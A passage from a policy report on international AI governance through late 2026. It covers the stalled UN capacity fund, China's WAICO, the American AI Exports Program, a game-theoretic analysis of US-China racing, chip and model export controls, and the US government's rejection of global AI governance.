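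The fund has made little progress. Instead of creating it in the Global Digital Compact, member states asked the Secretary-General to suggest voluntary ways to pay for AI capacity building, taking the advisory body's idea into account. At the AI summit in India in February 2026, Guterres set a target of $3 billion. He was still promoting the fund at the Global Dialogue in Geneva in July, and the next step was a recommendation to the General Assembly, according to *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026). By early December there was no public record of any government pledging money to it.

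Even the full $3 billion would be a small sum for this purpose. At the prices LAION assumed in 2023, it would buy about 60,000 advanced chips. That is fewer than 450 for each of the 134 members of the Group of 77, the main bloc of developing countries at the UN, with no money left for training or data. A regional centre shared by several countries would make much better use of the money.

Donors have been willing to fund related work elsewhere. Current AI, a partnership for public-interest AI launched at the Paris summit in February 2025, began with $400 million from governments, foundations and companies and hoped to raise $2.5 billion over five years. It funds projects such as open data sets and tools, but does not give poorer states any regular entitlement to frontier AI. Its funding still suggests that the UN fund's trouble is not simply a lack of available money.

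The network has done better. Graylin and colleagues report that more than 20 states had nominated centres for it by July 2026. Several of its members took part in a forum in Shanghai that month, according to Fudan University's *Multiple Major Achievements Released for the First Time!* (2026). The network has probably done better because it costs little, since a government can nominate a university institute it already funds and the UN only has to connect the centres. But these centres mostly offer expertise, and those in countries short of chips have little computing power to share.

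Governments want more than this. Graylin and colleagues describe more than 1,500 submissions to the Geneva dialogue, in which most non-government groups put safety first while governments gave priority to capacity building. Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) suggests that countries form compute coalitions, pooling chips and expertise so that they depend less on the United States and China. One of its examples is Brazil's national AI plan, which supports 100 joint research projects with Latin American and African partners. Chatham House did not think the UN process could compete with the groupings led by the United States and China. Of the two, China's grouping is the more ambitious institution.

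### WAICO's founding agreement

The strongest candidate for this role is WAICO, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. Premier Li Qiang proposed it in Shanghai in July 2025, and representatives of 29 countries signed the founding agreement there on July 16, 2026. Unlike the AI summits or the network of institutes, it is a formal organization with a treaty. *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement on the Establishment of the World Artificial* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026) describes it as an independent intergovernmental body, headquartered in Shanghai, that follows the purposes of the UN Charter.

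The first signatories included China, Russia, Indonesia, Pakistan, Kazakhstan and Laos. The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* also lists Brazil, Serbia, Cuba, Venezuela and ten African countries. Brunei, Dominica, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam followed on July 30 and 31, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). By November China counted 38 founding members, none of them a major Western democracy.

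WAICO's objectives include increasing access to AI technologies and services, which is the core of benefit distribution, but its main functions are less obviously about sharing. RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), from a communications body of post-Soviet states, lists them as harmonizing technical standards, making systems work together and supporting open-source AI. These would do more for a country that already has computers and engineers than for a health ministry that has neither.

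WAICO has a Council of members that makes decisions and a Secretariat that carries them out, according to SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*. The Council can admit observers, including non-member states, and can set up subsidiary bodies and working groups. SESEC sees WAICO as a counterpart to the Global Partnership on AI, aimed at developing countries.

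WAICO's funding is much less clear. Article 9 of the agreement covers financing, and members owe annual contributions, but no budget figure was public by early December. A Chinese research institute, the Zhongjiao Open Source Innovation Research Institute, says that WAICO provides a dedicated fund for training and computing infrastructure in developing countries, according to *World AI Cooperation Organisation established in Shanghai*. If that is right, the fund would make WAICO a real distributor of benefits. But the Chinese foreign ministry mentioned no such fund when it described the agreement in July or the organization's plans in November.

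Members can leave WAICO with a year's written notice but must still pay what they owe (Magliveras, 2026). Magliveras, a professor of international law, thinks WAICO's future would be in doubt without substantial growth, and that some members might then consider withdrawing. Many signatories are poor, so their contributions are unlikely to pay for much computing power, and a large programme would in practice need Chinese money.

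WAICO had not started operating by late 2026 either. China's legislature approved the agreement on November 6. Three days later, a foreign ministry spokesman said China was the first country to ratify it and described the organization as still being prepared, according to Xinhua. Russia's government accepted the agreement on November 18 and told its foreign ministry to notify China, the Russian broadcaster Vesti reported. By early December, there was no public sign that the agreement had entered into force or that WAICO had adopted a programme of work.

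The closest thing to a first benefit is Xi Jinping's promise at the July conference to offer people from developing countries 5,000 places on AI training courses over five years. He also promised cooperation centres with the African Union and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations. The training offer amounts to seven or eight places a year for each member of the Group of 77, which could make a noticeable difference to a small country's AI ministry, but not to its economy. The offer is also China's own, and China could have made it without founding an organization.

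### China's account and its critics

China presents WAICO as meeting a demand that richer countries have neglected. According to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026), Xi called it a response to the call of the Global South, a common name for developing countries. The Chinese state newspaper *Economic Daily* argued in November that technology was advancing quickly while its governance was fragmented and developing countries were badly underrepresented. The foreign ministry says the organization will focus on practical cooperation and capacity building.

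Guterres gave this account some support. He attended the signing and told the conference that AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries or a handful of companies". The complaint that developing countries are underrepresented is also fair, since the G7 and the network of institutes include few of them.

Critics see WAICO as a bid for influence. They include Blablová and other researchers whose short comments the Central European Institute of Asian Studies collected in *China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the Future of AI Governance*. According to one comment, Serbia's membership gives early legitimacy to an organization designed to make Beijing's alternative to rights-based AI governance seem normal, though China's leadership in the field is so far more an aspiration than a fact. According to another, it may be wrong to start by viewing WAICO as a body for setting norms.

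Graylin and colleagues describe the disagreement more fully. On one reading, WAICO is a parallel institution that will set standards and make its members dependent on Chinese technology before the UN agrees on anything binding. On the other, WAICO could work with the proposed Global Fund because their agendas of training, data and computing power are so similar. Alvin Wang Graylin, who wrote that part, thinks the first reading is right about China's intentions and the second is right about what WAICO would do. He recommends that Western countries engage with WAICO, for example as observers, because a boycott would leave the subject to China.

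Both readings can be true. If China pays for a data centre in Tanzania that runs Chinese models on Chinese chips, Tanzanian hospitals could benefit a great deal, but Tanzania would also find it harder to change supplier. Its government might willingly accept that if the alternative was to depend on an American supplier or have no data centre. The functions on RCC's list give the critics some support, since common standards tend to favour the companies that helped write them, but benefits that create dependence can still be real.

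It is also unclear how much China can share in practice. Chinese developers told Graylin that Huawei's chips were about two generations behind the best foreign ones, and that the developers still trained frontier models largely on foreign hardware outside China. China is unlikely to give away many advanced chips while its own companies are short of them. It has far more to offer in models, because Chinese companies publish strong ones for anyone to download. But countries can use these models without joining WAICO, and the companies told Graylin that they publish them mainly for commercial reasons.

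China may also become less open. In October 2026 it proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, as AsiaOne reported in *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The draft exempts technology that is already public and access through websites and apps, but it covers deploying restricted models abroad. If China adopts it, WAICO members could keep using the best Chinese models over the internet but might need a Chinese licence to run unpublished ones in their own data centres. China would then control its most sensitive technology much as Ho and colleagues recommended for the Collaborative, except that one government would make the decisions.

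### The American AI Exports Program

The United States also offers other countries access to AI, but through commercial exports. President Trump ordered the creation of the American AI Exports Program in July 2025, and the Commerce Department launched it that October. Groups of companies propose complete packages of chips, data centres, models, security and applications for foreign buyers. The government chooses packages to promote and can support them with loans, loan guarantees, investment and insurance against political risk. One stated aim is to reduce other countries' dependence on AI from America's adversaries.

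The program could spread frontier AI faster than WAICO or the UN. American companies have the best models and chips, commercial deals don't require a vote in an assembly, and buyers get equipment designed to work together. Countries that can pay, such as Saudi Arabia or the United Arab Emirates, may not need any other way to get frontier AI.

A poorer country would have to borrow. If the health ministry's government took an American-backed loan for a small data centre, it would get its X-ray system but have to repay the loan whether or not the system saved money. The companies would set the prices of later upgrades, and the government would have no board seat and no right to a minimum supply. Under a pooled scheme like Gavi, donors would pay most of the cost and choose recipients by need. In the American program, companies choose the markets, so the countries with the least money and the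 weakest electricity supply are likely to be served last.

The United States also attaches conditions, but they differ from the IAEA's. Packages must comply with American export controls, which are meant to keep sensitive technology away from rivals, but buyers do not have to join an international system of safety rules. The program therefore does not use countries' demand for AI to encourage them to regulate it, which was one of the main attractions of conditional access.

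The American effort to spread its AI abroad is not entirely commercial. In February 2026 the American government announced a Tech Corps within the Peace Corps, which would send volunteers to help partner countries use American AI. The program resembles China's training places in its purpose and modest scale.

### Is the role still empty?

This role was still empty in early December 2026 because neither WAICO nor any other body yet met the four conditions for filling it.

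WAICO does best on mandate. Its founding objectives include wider access to AI, although the published summaries don't mention frontier systems in particular. It fails on work under way, and also on money unless the fund that the Zhongjiao Institute describes exists. China participates, but the United States, which has the best models and most of the computing power, does not. WAICO could still be useful without it, because a single rich supplier can do a lot of good without anyone else's consent.

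The American program has money, the leading technology and the support of the most important government, but it has the wrong mandate, which is to win customers for American companies. The Global Fund has the right purpose but no money, and the capacity network covers too little of the work.

The conclusion that this body is missing is less certain than the same conclusion about the other three. WAICO already has a treaty, a headquarters city and a growing membership, and China could supply the missing budget by itself. If the treaty enters into force and WAICO starts giving its members computing time, or reliable access to the strongest Chinese models, it will do much of what the proposed organization was meant to do, though only for the countries that have joined.

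## Rivalry between the United States and China

American and Chinese companies build most of the world's frontier AI, and the simplest explanation for the missing institutions is that neither government trusts the other enough to accept a binding rule. Each fears that a rule would leave the other with an advantage. A limit on computing power, for example, could preserve the American lead in chips, or waste it if Chinese developers got around the limit with better algorithms. Each also fears that the other would agree to a rule, break it in secret, and be discovered too late.

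### A game between two rivals

Suppose each country can either hold back or race. The first number in each cell is what the United States gets, and the second is what China gets.

| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **United States holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **United States races** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

The United States scores one point more by racing, whatever China does. It gets 4 instead of 3 if China holds back, and 1 instead of 0 if China races. China faces the same choice, so both race and get 1 each, although each would have gotten 3 if both had held back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

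Suppose the two countries agree to hold back, and an agency imposes a penalty of 2 on any country it catches racing. If the probability of detection is p, a country that cheats while its partner keeps the agreement has an expected payoff of 4 − 2p. This is less than the 3 it would get by keeping the agreement only if p is greater than one half. Cheating is worth 2.8 if the chance of detection is 60%, so a country does better by keeping the agreement, but it is worth 3.2 if the chance is 40%, and the agreement fails.

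A government that expects its partner to cheat faces the same threshold, because it compares 1 − 2p with 0. Good enough detection can therefore make up for a complete lack of trust, as long as the agency punishes both countries when both cheat. The size of the penalty matters just as much. A penalty of 4 would work if the chance of detection were just above one in four, but a penalty of less than 1 would not work even if the agency caught every violation. It is hard to see who would impose a heavy penalty on the United States or China, since each can veto any UN Security Council decision to punish it.

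*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) analyses a game with the same order of payoffs, played between a leader and a follower. Either country will give up at most the difference between its payoffs from cooperation and from a race to get verification, which would be 2 in the table above. The paper also assumes that a country that starts racing cannot stop before the round ends, and that nobody can punish it after it has broken out. Under these assumptions, detection helps only if it comes early enough for the other side to respond.

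The table assumes that each government cares only about its own payoff. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026), a country's security is its own capability minus some fraction of its rival's. Applying this idea to the table makes the dilemma much worse. If each government subtracts half of the other's payoff from its own, mutual restraint is worth only 1.5, while racing alone is still worth 4. The gain from cheating rises from 1 to 2.5, so a penalty of 2 is too small even if detection is certain. If each subtracts all of the other's payoff, mutual restraint and mutual racing are both worth nothing, and there is no reason to negotiate.

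### Accidents and repeated dealings

The simple game leaves out the possibility that racing could end in a disaster for both countries. Suppose that if either country or both race, there is a 30% chance of an accident that leaves both with nothing. Racing alone is then worth 2.8 instead of 4, so a country that trusts its partner will hold back even without a penalty for cheating. But a country that expects its partner to race will still race, because 0.7 is better than 0. Inspectors would therefore still be useful, mainly to reassure each country that the other is not racing.

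*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) similarly concludes that the more a real agreement reduces the risk of catastrophe, the more a country loses by abandoning it. The paper also suggests comparing agreements by how much the first country to defect would improve its chance of winning the race. An agreement that left each side a few weeks from a decisive lead would be much less stable than one that left them years away.

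Whether the two countries face a dilemma can depend on how large they think the risk is. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) uses a game in which two players each get a payoff of 2 in a round if both choose the unsafe option, but only 1 if both choose the safe one. If they ignore the risk, they face no dilemma, because both are better off racing. Over the whole game, two players who are always safe can expect 59 each, while two who are always unsafe can each expect 68 multiplied by their chance of avoiding disaster. Safety is therefore better for both only if the risk of disaster is above about 13%.

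A government that thinks AI's safety risks are small would refuse to limit its AI development even if it trusted its rival completely. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent may be close to this position. He said in June 2026 that China getting ahead was the biggest risk from AI, greater than safety problems or job losses, according to the *Trade 'n Tech Dispatch* (2026) from ICAS, a Washington think tank that studies US-China relations. Better inspections would do little to persuade someone who firmly held that view.

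Cooperation is easier when countries deal with each other repeatedly. If they play the original game every year, each can respond to cheating by racing from then on. A cheater gains 1 in the first year and loses 2 in every later year, so cheating is worthwhile only if the cheater values each year at less than a third of the year before. Many international agreements probably survive this way without anyone to enforce them. But the argument fails if one round can settle the contest permanently, and some people in both countries expect superintelligence to do that.

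### Controls on chips and models

There is very strong evidence that the two governments see each other as rivals. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022. In November 2026, the best chip China could buy, with a licence, was Nvidia's second-tier H200. According to AsiaOne, Bessent said China had ordered few of them while it developed its own chips, and was probably many years behind.

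Chinese companies could also rent American chips in other countries, and a new American rule is meant to prevent this. The rule requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese-owned companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). It also requires licences to send such chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for many American buyers there. The US government considers these five countries more likely than most to let chips reach unauthorized destinations, according to Tang's *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026).

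The rule took effect on November 19, the day Trump met Xi in Shenzhen. The Treasury, which leads the American side of the AI talks with China, wrote it with the National Security Council, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). The same officials were therefore negotiating with China about AI risks while limiting its access to AI hardware.

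China's draft export controls of October 2026 would ban exports of core technology from large models trained on sensitive national data and from AI agents used in defence or central government work, as well as the designs of some advanced AI chips, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026). Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry called the revision routine and said it was not aimed at any particular country. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), however, describes the draft as China's latest move to limit transfers of technology that it considers vital to its competition with the United States.

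Both explanations are plausible, because the same control can serve more than one purpose. The Chinese ministry also wanted to prevent misuse of AI that can write and modify malicious software. The United States similarly cited the danger of cyberattacks and biological weapons when it suspended exports of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 for 18 days in June. Both governments therefore have an interest in restricting the same dangerous technology, which an international agency could build on. Their controls are a sign of competition, but don't prove that it makes every agreement impossible.

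By early July, the American government had delayed publishing a blacklist of more than 100 Chinese companies, including the AI developer DeepSeek, to avoid raising tensions further, according to ICAS.

In June 2026 the United States hosted a meeting of Pax Silica, its initiative to secure supplies of chips, AI and critical minerals. Ten new partners joined, bringing the total to 24. Three weeks later WAICO's founders signed their agreement in Shanghai. Experts at a private discussion summarized by Tanner and colleagues worried that the two groups would encourage people to see AI governance as a contest between two blocs. Yet the United States and China both took part in the UN dialogue in Geneva that July, and Kazakhstan joined both groups, so some countries evidently do not want to choose between them.

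### How each side describes the problem

Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, sees the two governments increasingly agreeing that AI safety is important while their distrust grows. She is deputy director of a security research centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing. After the Chinese company Moonshot AI released its Kimi K3 model, Bessent raised the possibility of sanctions on Chinese AI companies, and China's commerce ministry accused Washington of double standards. A Chinese government database reported what it called a backdoor in Anthropic's Claude, and the Chinese company Alibaba then banned its staff from using Claude.

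Xiao blames both governments. Washington wants to discuss shared risks but treats Chinese AI development itself as a threat, while Beijing asks for serious technical talks but has not published an agenda for them. She thinks the main obstacles are political rather than technical, and recommends avoiding new sanctions or technology restrictions just before a dialogue. The United States imposed such measures in November, but the presidents still met and, by Bessent's account, reached their agreement on military AI. The restrictions may have made the talks less productive.

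In *Challenges and Opportunities for US-China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance*, written at Sandia National Laboratories, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, Camp and Bachman (2025) list commercial and technological competition as one obstacle to collaboration. They also describe disagreements over how much authority the United Nations should have and which values AI rules should reflect. Disagreements like these can prevent a treaty even between countries that do not fear each other.

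### The Cold War counterexample

The United States and the Soviet Union were at least as hostile as the United States and China are now, and they still helped found the IAEA. An international conference approved the agency's statute on October 23, 1956, the day Hungarians began an uprising that Soviet troops later crushed. Both superpowers joined the following year. In August 1967, during the Vietnam War, they presented identical drafts of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The treaty opened for signature in July 1968, seven weeks before the Soviet-led invasion of Czechoslovakia. The invasion delayed American ratification, but the treaty came into force in 1970.

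This history shows that rival powers can create a strong international agency. It only partly answers the problem in the game, because the treaty reflected the superpowers' shared wish to keep the bomb from everyone else and did not require either of them to limit its own arsenal. Both kept building weapons, and the Soviet stockpile grew for almost two more decades, to roughly 40,000 warheads.

Rivalry between the United States and the Soviet Union ended the Baruch Plan, but the less demanding IAEA later succeeded. This suggests that rivalry affects what an agency is allowed to do more than whether it can exist. For AI, the closest equivalent would be an agency that kept dangerous models away from criminals and terrorists but did not limit the American and Chinese governments. Xiao thinks preventing misuse by such groups is the most promising subject for early cooperation.

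AI differs from nuclear weapons in 1968, when only five countries had tested them and the technology was expensive and secret. Chinese companies publish strong AI models for anyone to download, and many of their customers are in the countries that an agency would want to restrict. China might therefore see a ban on spreading powerful models as another way to hold back its companies, and the United States might see an exception for them as a loophole. The two countries would have to agree on which models count as dangerous, which is much harder than it was for nuclear weapons.

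### Why is there no club without China?

Rivalry with China does not fully explain the gap, because the United States and its allies could have built an agency or a joint project by themselves. By the UN panel's figures, countries other than China have about 85% of the computing power in the world's largest AI supercomputers. The IAEA and the Non-Proliferation Treaty also began without communist China, which tested its first bomb in 1964 but did not join the agency until 1984 or the treaty until 1992.

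Rivalry has often encouraged allies to create institutions. In 1949 the United States and its partners founded NATO and set up CoCom, a committee that for more than 40 years coordinated their limits on technology sales to the Soviet bloc. Competition with China ought to have given today's allies a similar reason to organize.

The game partly explains why a licensing agency was never built. An agency that covered only American and allied companies could slow one side while China raced, the outcome with a payoff of 0. Bessent made a related argument in November, when he said American laboratories had to keep their lead as the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. But how well this explanation holds depends on how much licensing would slow the companies down. Allies could also have imposed costs on China by shutting uncertified Chinese models out of their markets, as in the certification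 scheme proposed by Trager and colleagues.

Rivalry does much less to explain why no joint project was built, because such a project would make the allies stronger. It also does little to explain the lack of an emergency body, which could warn allied governments about an incident without slowing anyone's research. Camp and Bachman suggested Britain and Japan as partners for the United States if cooperation with China proved impossible. Pax Silica shows that Washington can organize a large group without China when it wants to. But the group's founding declaration is not binding, and its first projects are modest. The State Department planned three funding agreements worth between $1 million and $50 million each, beginning with a system to track shipments through Panama's ports.

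One likely reason is that the United States had little need of its allies. Its companies already had the leading models and most of the chips, and sharing them would create more opportunities for theft. Washington's actions in June 2026 showed that it was far from treating frontier AI as a resource to share with allies. Anthropic had just extended access to Mythos, its most advanced model, to governments and institutions in 15 partner countries. Less than two weeks later, the American government ordered the company to cut off all foreign users, as Winter-Levy (2026) recounts in *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race*. According to ICAS, allies received no notice and had no say in the decision. The government later lifted the restriction.

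A government that depends on American models might hesitate to join an international body that annoyed the US government. Many Pax Silica members wanted reassurance that they would keep their access, according to the discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarized. Some firms were switching to Chinese models or using both American and Chinese ones. Singapore called for a UN convention on AI safeguards in September, and in November it was on the list of countries needing licences for American chips.

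Middle powers also disagree about what to do. Winter-Levy describes some that want their own models, others that want to pool resources, and others that hope to control an essential part of the supply chain. The best choice depends on how fast AI improves and how far the best models stay ahead of cheap alternatives. If progress is fast and the gap is large, a country may do best by controlling something the United States needs. The Netherlands can bargain with Washington on its own because a Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines needed for the most advanced chips. If it joined a club of middle powers, it would have to share that advantage, and countries with nothing similar would gain the most.

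Canada shows how governments can cooperate without committing to one organization. It has chosen to build its own AI capacity, pass narrower laws and join different coalitions for different issues, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Canada's AI Playbook* (2026). Some Canadian foreign-policy experts want to go further and have proposed a charter with the European Union, modelled on the Atlantic Charter of 1941. Tapscott (2026), in *Middle Powers in the New Technology Order*, supported the proposal and wanted the charter to cover AI governance as well as technological independence. A charter could state common aims, but it would not supply the chips or the access to models that an agency or a frontier laboratory needs.

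The new European laboratory and the 21-country statement on frontier AI went ahead without either China or the United States. Castillo and Kurtenbach (2026) report in *APEC serves as a backdrop for big power politics* that Trump promised at the Shenzhen summit in November to oppose "globalist" efforts to regulate AI. Any allied body that needed American chips, models or inspections would have to overcome that opposition even if China had no AI industry.

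## Opposition from the United States government

President Donald Trump's promise in Shenzhen to oppose "globalist" regulation of AI broke with earlier American policy, including that of his own first term. In 2019 the United States endorsed the OECD's AI principles, and the next year it helped to found the Global Partnership on AI, according to CSIS. It did not oppose global governance of AI as such until 2025, about two years after the first proposals for new institutions. This timing helps to show how far American opposition explains why the institutions were never built.

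### Support without an agency

Joe Biden's administration joined most of the international AI initiatives of 2023 and 2024. It signed the declaration at the first AI summit and hosted the first meeting of the network of institutes in San Francisco. In March 2024 it led the UN General Assembly's resolution on safe, secure and trustworthy AI, which more than 120 countries co-sponsored (Mills, 2026, *UN Pushes AI Governance as China Courts Developing Nations*). That July it supported a Chinese resolution on helping developing countries build AI skills. Neither resolution was binding or created an organization.

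The Biden administration's strongest commitment was a Council of Europe treaty on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law, which it signed in September 2024. The treaty binds countries that ratify it, but each country decides how to apply its principles to private companies, and no international inspector examines the companies' models. The United States had not ratified the treaty when Biden left office.

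At home, Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies to report training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP to the government and share the results of their safety tests. Companies did not need permission for these runs, and the threshold was a hundred times higher than the one Trager and colleagues suggested for requiring a licence. Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office.

The Biden administration does not seem to have publicly backed an international agency that would license or inspect frontier models. When the UN Security Council first discussed AI, in July 2023, the United States warned against using it to censor or repress people, according to ThePrint's *UN Security Council holds first meeting to address risks of artificial intelligence*. That warning was about what governments might do with AI, and was hardly an argument for giving an intergovernmental body more power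 over it.

Even with a president's support, an agency with authority over American companies would probably have needed either new legislation or a treaty, which requires the consent of two-thirds of the senators voting. In 1999 the Senate rejected the treaty banning nuclear tests, although President Bill Clinton had signed it in 1996.

### From Paris to Delhi

At the Paris summit in February 2025, the new administration refused to sign the non-binding final declaration. Vice President JD Vance told the summit that nobody would win the AI future by "hand-wringing about safety", according to Axios' *The world pushes ahead on AI safety*. CSIS notes that American officials had not yet explicitly rejected global governance.

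The US government's AI Action Plan, released in July, supported cooperation among like-minded countries. But it objected that too many international efforts had promoted "burdensome regulations" and vague codes of conduct, or had been influenced by Chinese companies trying to shape standards for surveillance (quoted in Nextgov, *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on 'real-world harms'*).

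In August the administration did not object when the General Assembly created the scientific panel and the Global Dialogue by consensus, although it was willing to stand alone on another text that day. At the same meeting, the American delegate called for a recorded vote on a routine text about cooperation with a group of former Soviet states and cast the only vote against it, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*.

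The government took a much harder line in September. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Security Council that the United States totally rejected "all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control and global governance" of AI. The Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI* places the speech one day before the Dialogue's launch, which American officials did not attend.

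By February 2026 the United States was voting against the panel it had allowed the Assembly to create.

| Date | General Assembly decision | Result | American position |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | Resolution on safe, secure and trustworthy AI | Consensus | Led it |
| July 2024 | Resolution on AI capacity building | Consensus | Supported it |
| August 2025 | Creation of the scientific panel and the Global Dialogue | Consensus | Did not call for a vote |
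| February 2026 | Appointment of the panel's 40 members | 117 for, 2 against, 2 abstentions | Voted against |

Paraguay cast the other vote against the appointments, Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and the remaining 72 members did not vote. Ukraine supported the panel but objected to the Russian expert, who it said had close links with Russian institutions, including a state-owned bank. America's allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour alongside Russia and China, according to WTOP's *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026).

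The American representative called the panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel*. She wanted the UN to concentrate on peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid, and to leave alone technologies that would decide economic and strategic competition. The panel is made up of scientists and has no power to regulate, so an administration that objects to it is unlikely to accept an agency with inspectors.

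Later that month Kratsios told the AI summit in Delhi: "We totally reject global governance of AI."

### The administration's reasons

The Delhi speech, *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (Kratsios, 2026), is also the fullest public account of the US government's reasons for its opposition. Its main theme is that fear of speculative risks would hold back a technology that could make people much richer. Kratsios compared AI to nuclear power, which he thought the world had left largely unused for decades. He also said that a focus on safety protects established companies from competitors and shuts developing countries out of the AI economy.

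The nuclear comparison is a weaker argument against an international AI agency than it sounds. Nuclear power stalled in many countries because of high costs, national regulation and public alarm after accidents. The IAEA has promoted nuclear energy since it was founded, and France was a member when it built the reactors that supply most of its electricity.

Kratsios's second theme was self-government. He said that rules for AI must be local because they should suit the needs of particular people. He described international efforts as either purely symbolic or a sacrifice of national self-determination, and warned that central control justified by safety could be used for tyranny. These objections apply more to an international authority with its own inspectors than to jurisdictional certification, under which national regulators would do the licensing. But certification would still pressure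 the United States to write foreign-approved standards into its law, which the administration would presumably also oppose.

Kratsios told other governments that they should pursue sovereignty by adopting the best available technology, much of it American, and running it under their own control. "They build it; it's yours," he said of American companies and their data centres. The order in June that cut off Anthropic's foreign users showed foreign governments that they could lose access to American models even if they owned the data centres.

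The administration also distrusts organizations that its rivals can influence, which is probably its most reasonable concern. CSIS thinks that China supports UN governance partly to weaken American leadership, and that rules made by international consensus would dilute American influence. Ukraine's complaint about the Russian expert is a small example of how such disputes can reach even a scientific body. Yet one goal of the Action Plan was to counter Chinese influence in international bodies, which is difficult to do from outside them. CSIS sees a leadership vacuum that China appears ready to fill.

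All of these reasons depend on a judgement about how dangerous AI is. At the Security Council, Kratsios called existential risk an "ideological fixation". If he is right, an international agency would impose large burdens and prevent little harm. A government that took the risk seriously might still worry about bureaucracy and Chinese influence, but it would have a reason to accept some of both.

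### What the administration was willing to coordinate

At an Atlantic Council event in early June 2026, Under Secretary of State Jacob Helberg said the administration was "highly skeptical of supranational bodies in the business of governance". But he saw potential benefits in working with other countries on "real-world harms" such as cyberattacks, threats to physical infrastructure and deepfakes. According to Nextgov, he said the administration had not yet decided how to proceed.

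Helberg's examples overlap with the work of an emergency body, which would spend much of its time on cyber incidents. But he was describing coordination between governments and did not suggest giving the job to a new organization.

Later that month he offered other countries "innovation sovereignty" as an alternative to global rules. He meant the ability to contribute to future breakthroughs, rather than ownership of every part of the supply chain, according to IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026). Tanner and colleagues report that the United States and 34 other countries signed a joint statement on this approach. So the administration could still attract considerable international support, at least for a statement about opportunity that required little of anyone.

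The US government's domestic policy in June was less consistent. On June 2, Trump signed an executive order that invites developers to give the government up to 30 days' access to some frontier models before release. Participation is voluntary, and the order expressly rules out mandatory licensing. But later that month, the government's action against Anthropic took two of the most capable American models offline worldwide (Rasser 2026, *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*).

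The American government withdrew a dangerous model from the whole world on its own, without a treaty or an agreed test for when such a step was justified. Advocates of an international enforcement agency wanted it to have roughly the same power, so the government's objection to such an agency is partly to sharing a power it already has.

### After the calls to slow down

On September 12, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked AI companies to improve their models more slowly. Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman supported the call. Trump responded on social media that the existential threat was a "hoax" and that the only safeguard AI needed was a "high IQ" president (Roytburg, 2026, *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'*). PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) reported that Congress did not hurry to act either.

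Ten days later Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. He compared people who warn about AI to people who warn about global warming, according to AFP's *Trump renames artificial intelligence as 'super intelligence', rejects international regulation of AI* (2026). He did promise some oversight by the Justice Department. On the same day, Secretary-General António Guterres asked for a multilateral framework to manage AI risks and said the leading countries must share information about new dangers, according to Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026).

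AI came up in 128 of the 194 statements in that week's UN debate, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). Four years earlier, it had come up in five. On September 23 the Security Council held its first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. Amodei told the council that no leader, company or nation could manage the technology alone, according to Reuters' *AI Leaders Warn UN of Security Risks as Systems Grow More Powerful* (2026). Kratsios replied for the United States that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". China's ambassador, Fu Cong, called AI "a shared asset for all humanity", according to The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026). Gold (2026), in *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety*,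 described the administration and its allies as isolated in wanting AI development to accelerate without government rules.

Three days after the meeting, the United States and China announced their channel for AI incidents. *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (Wu, 2026) reports that some experts thought such steps important even though the presidents' summit had produced no major breakthrough. The channel was the clearest change in American policy that autumn, and it fit what Helberg had said in June. The administration had become more willing to talk about AI risks, but no more willing to let an international body make decisions about them. In July it had also sent an official to the Global Dialogue, after missing the launch the year before.

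The companies' warnings did not change the government's position, and they may have irritated the people they were meant to persuade. Curi (2026) reported in *Washington's message to AI execs* that by late October, lawmakers and White House officials increasingly saw AI leaders as a political liability. In early December, VandeHei and Allen (2026) reported in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all appealed on the same day for strict limits. David Sacks, a Trump adviser, dismissed Amodei's plan as "regulatory capture", meaning a company's attempt to shape the rules for its own benefit.

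### How one government's refusal matters

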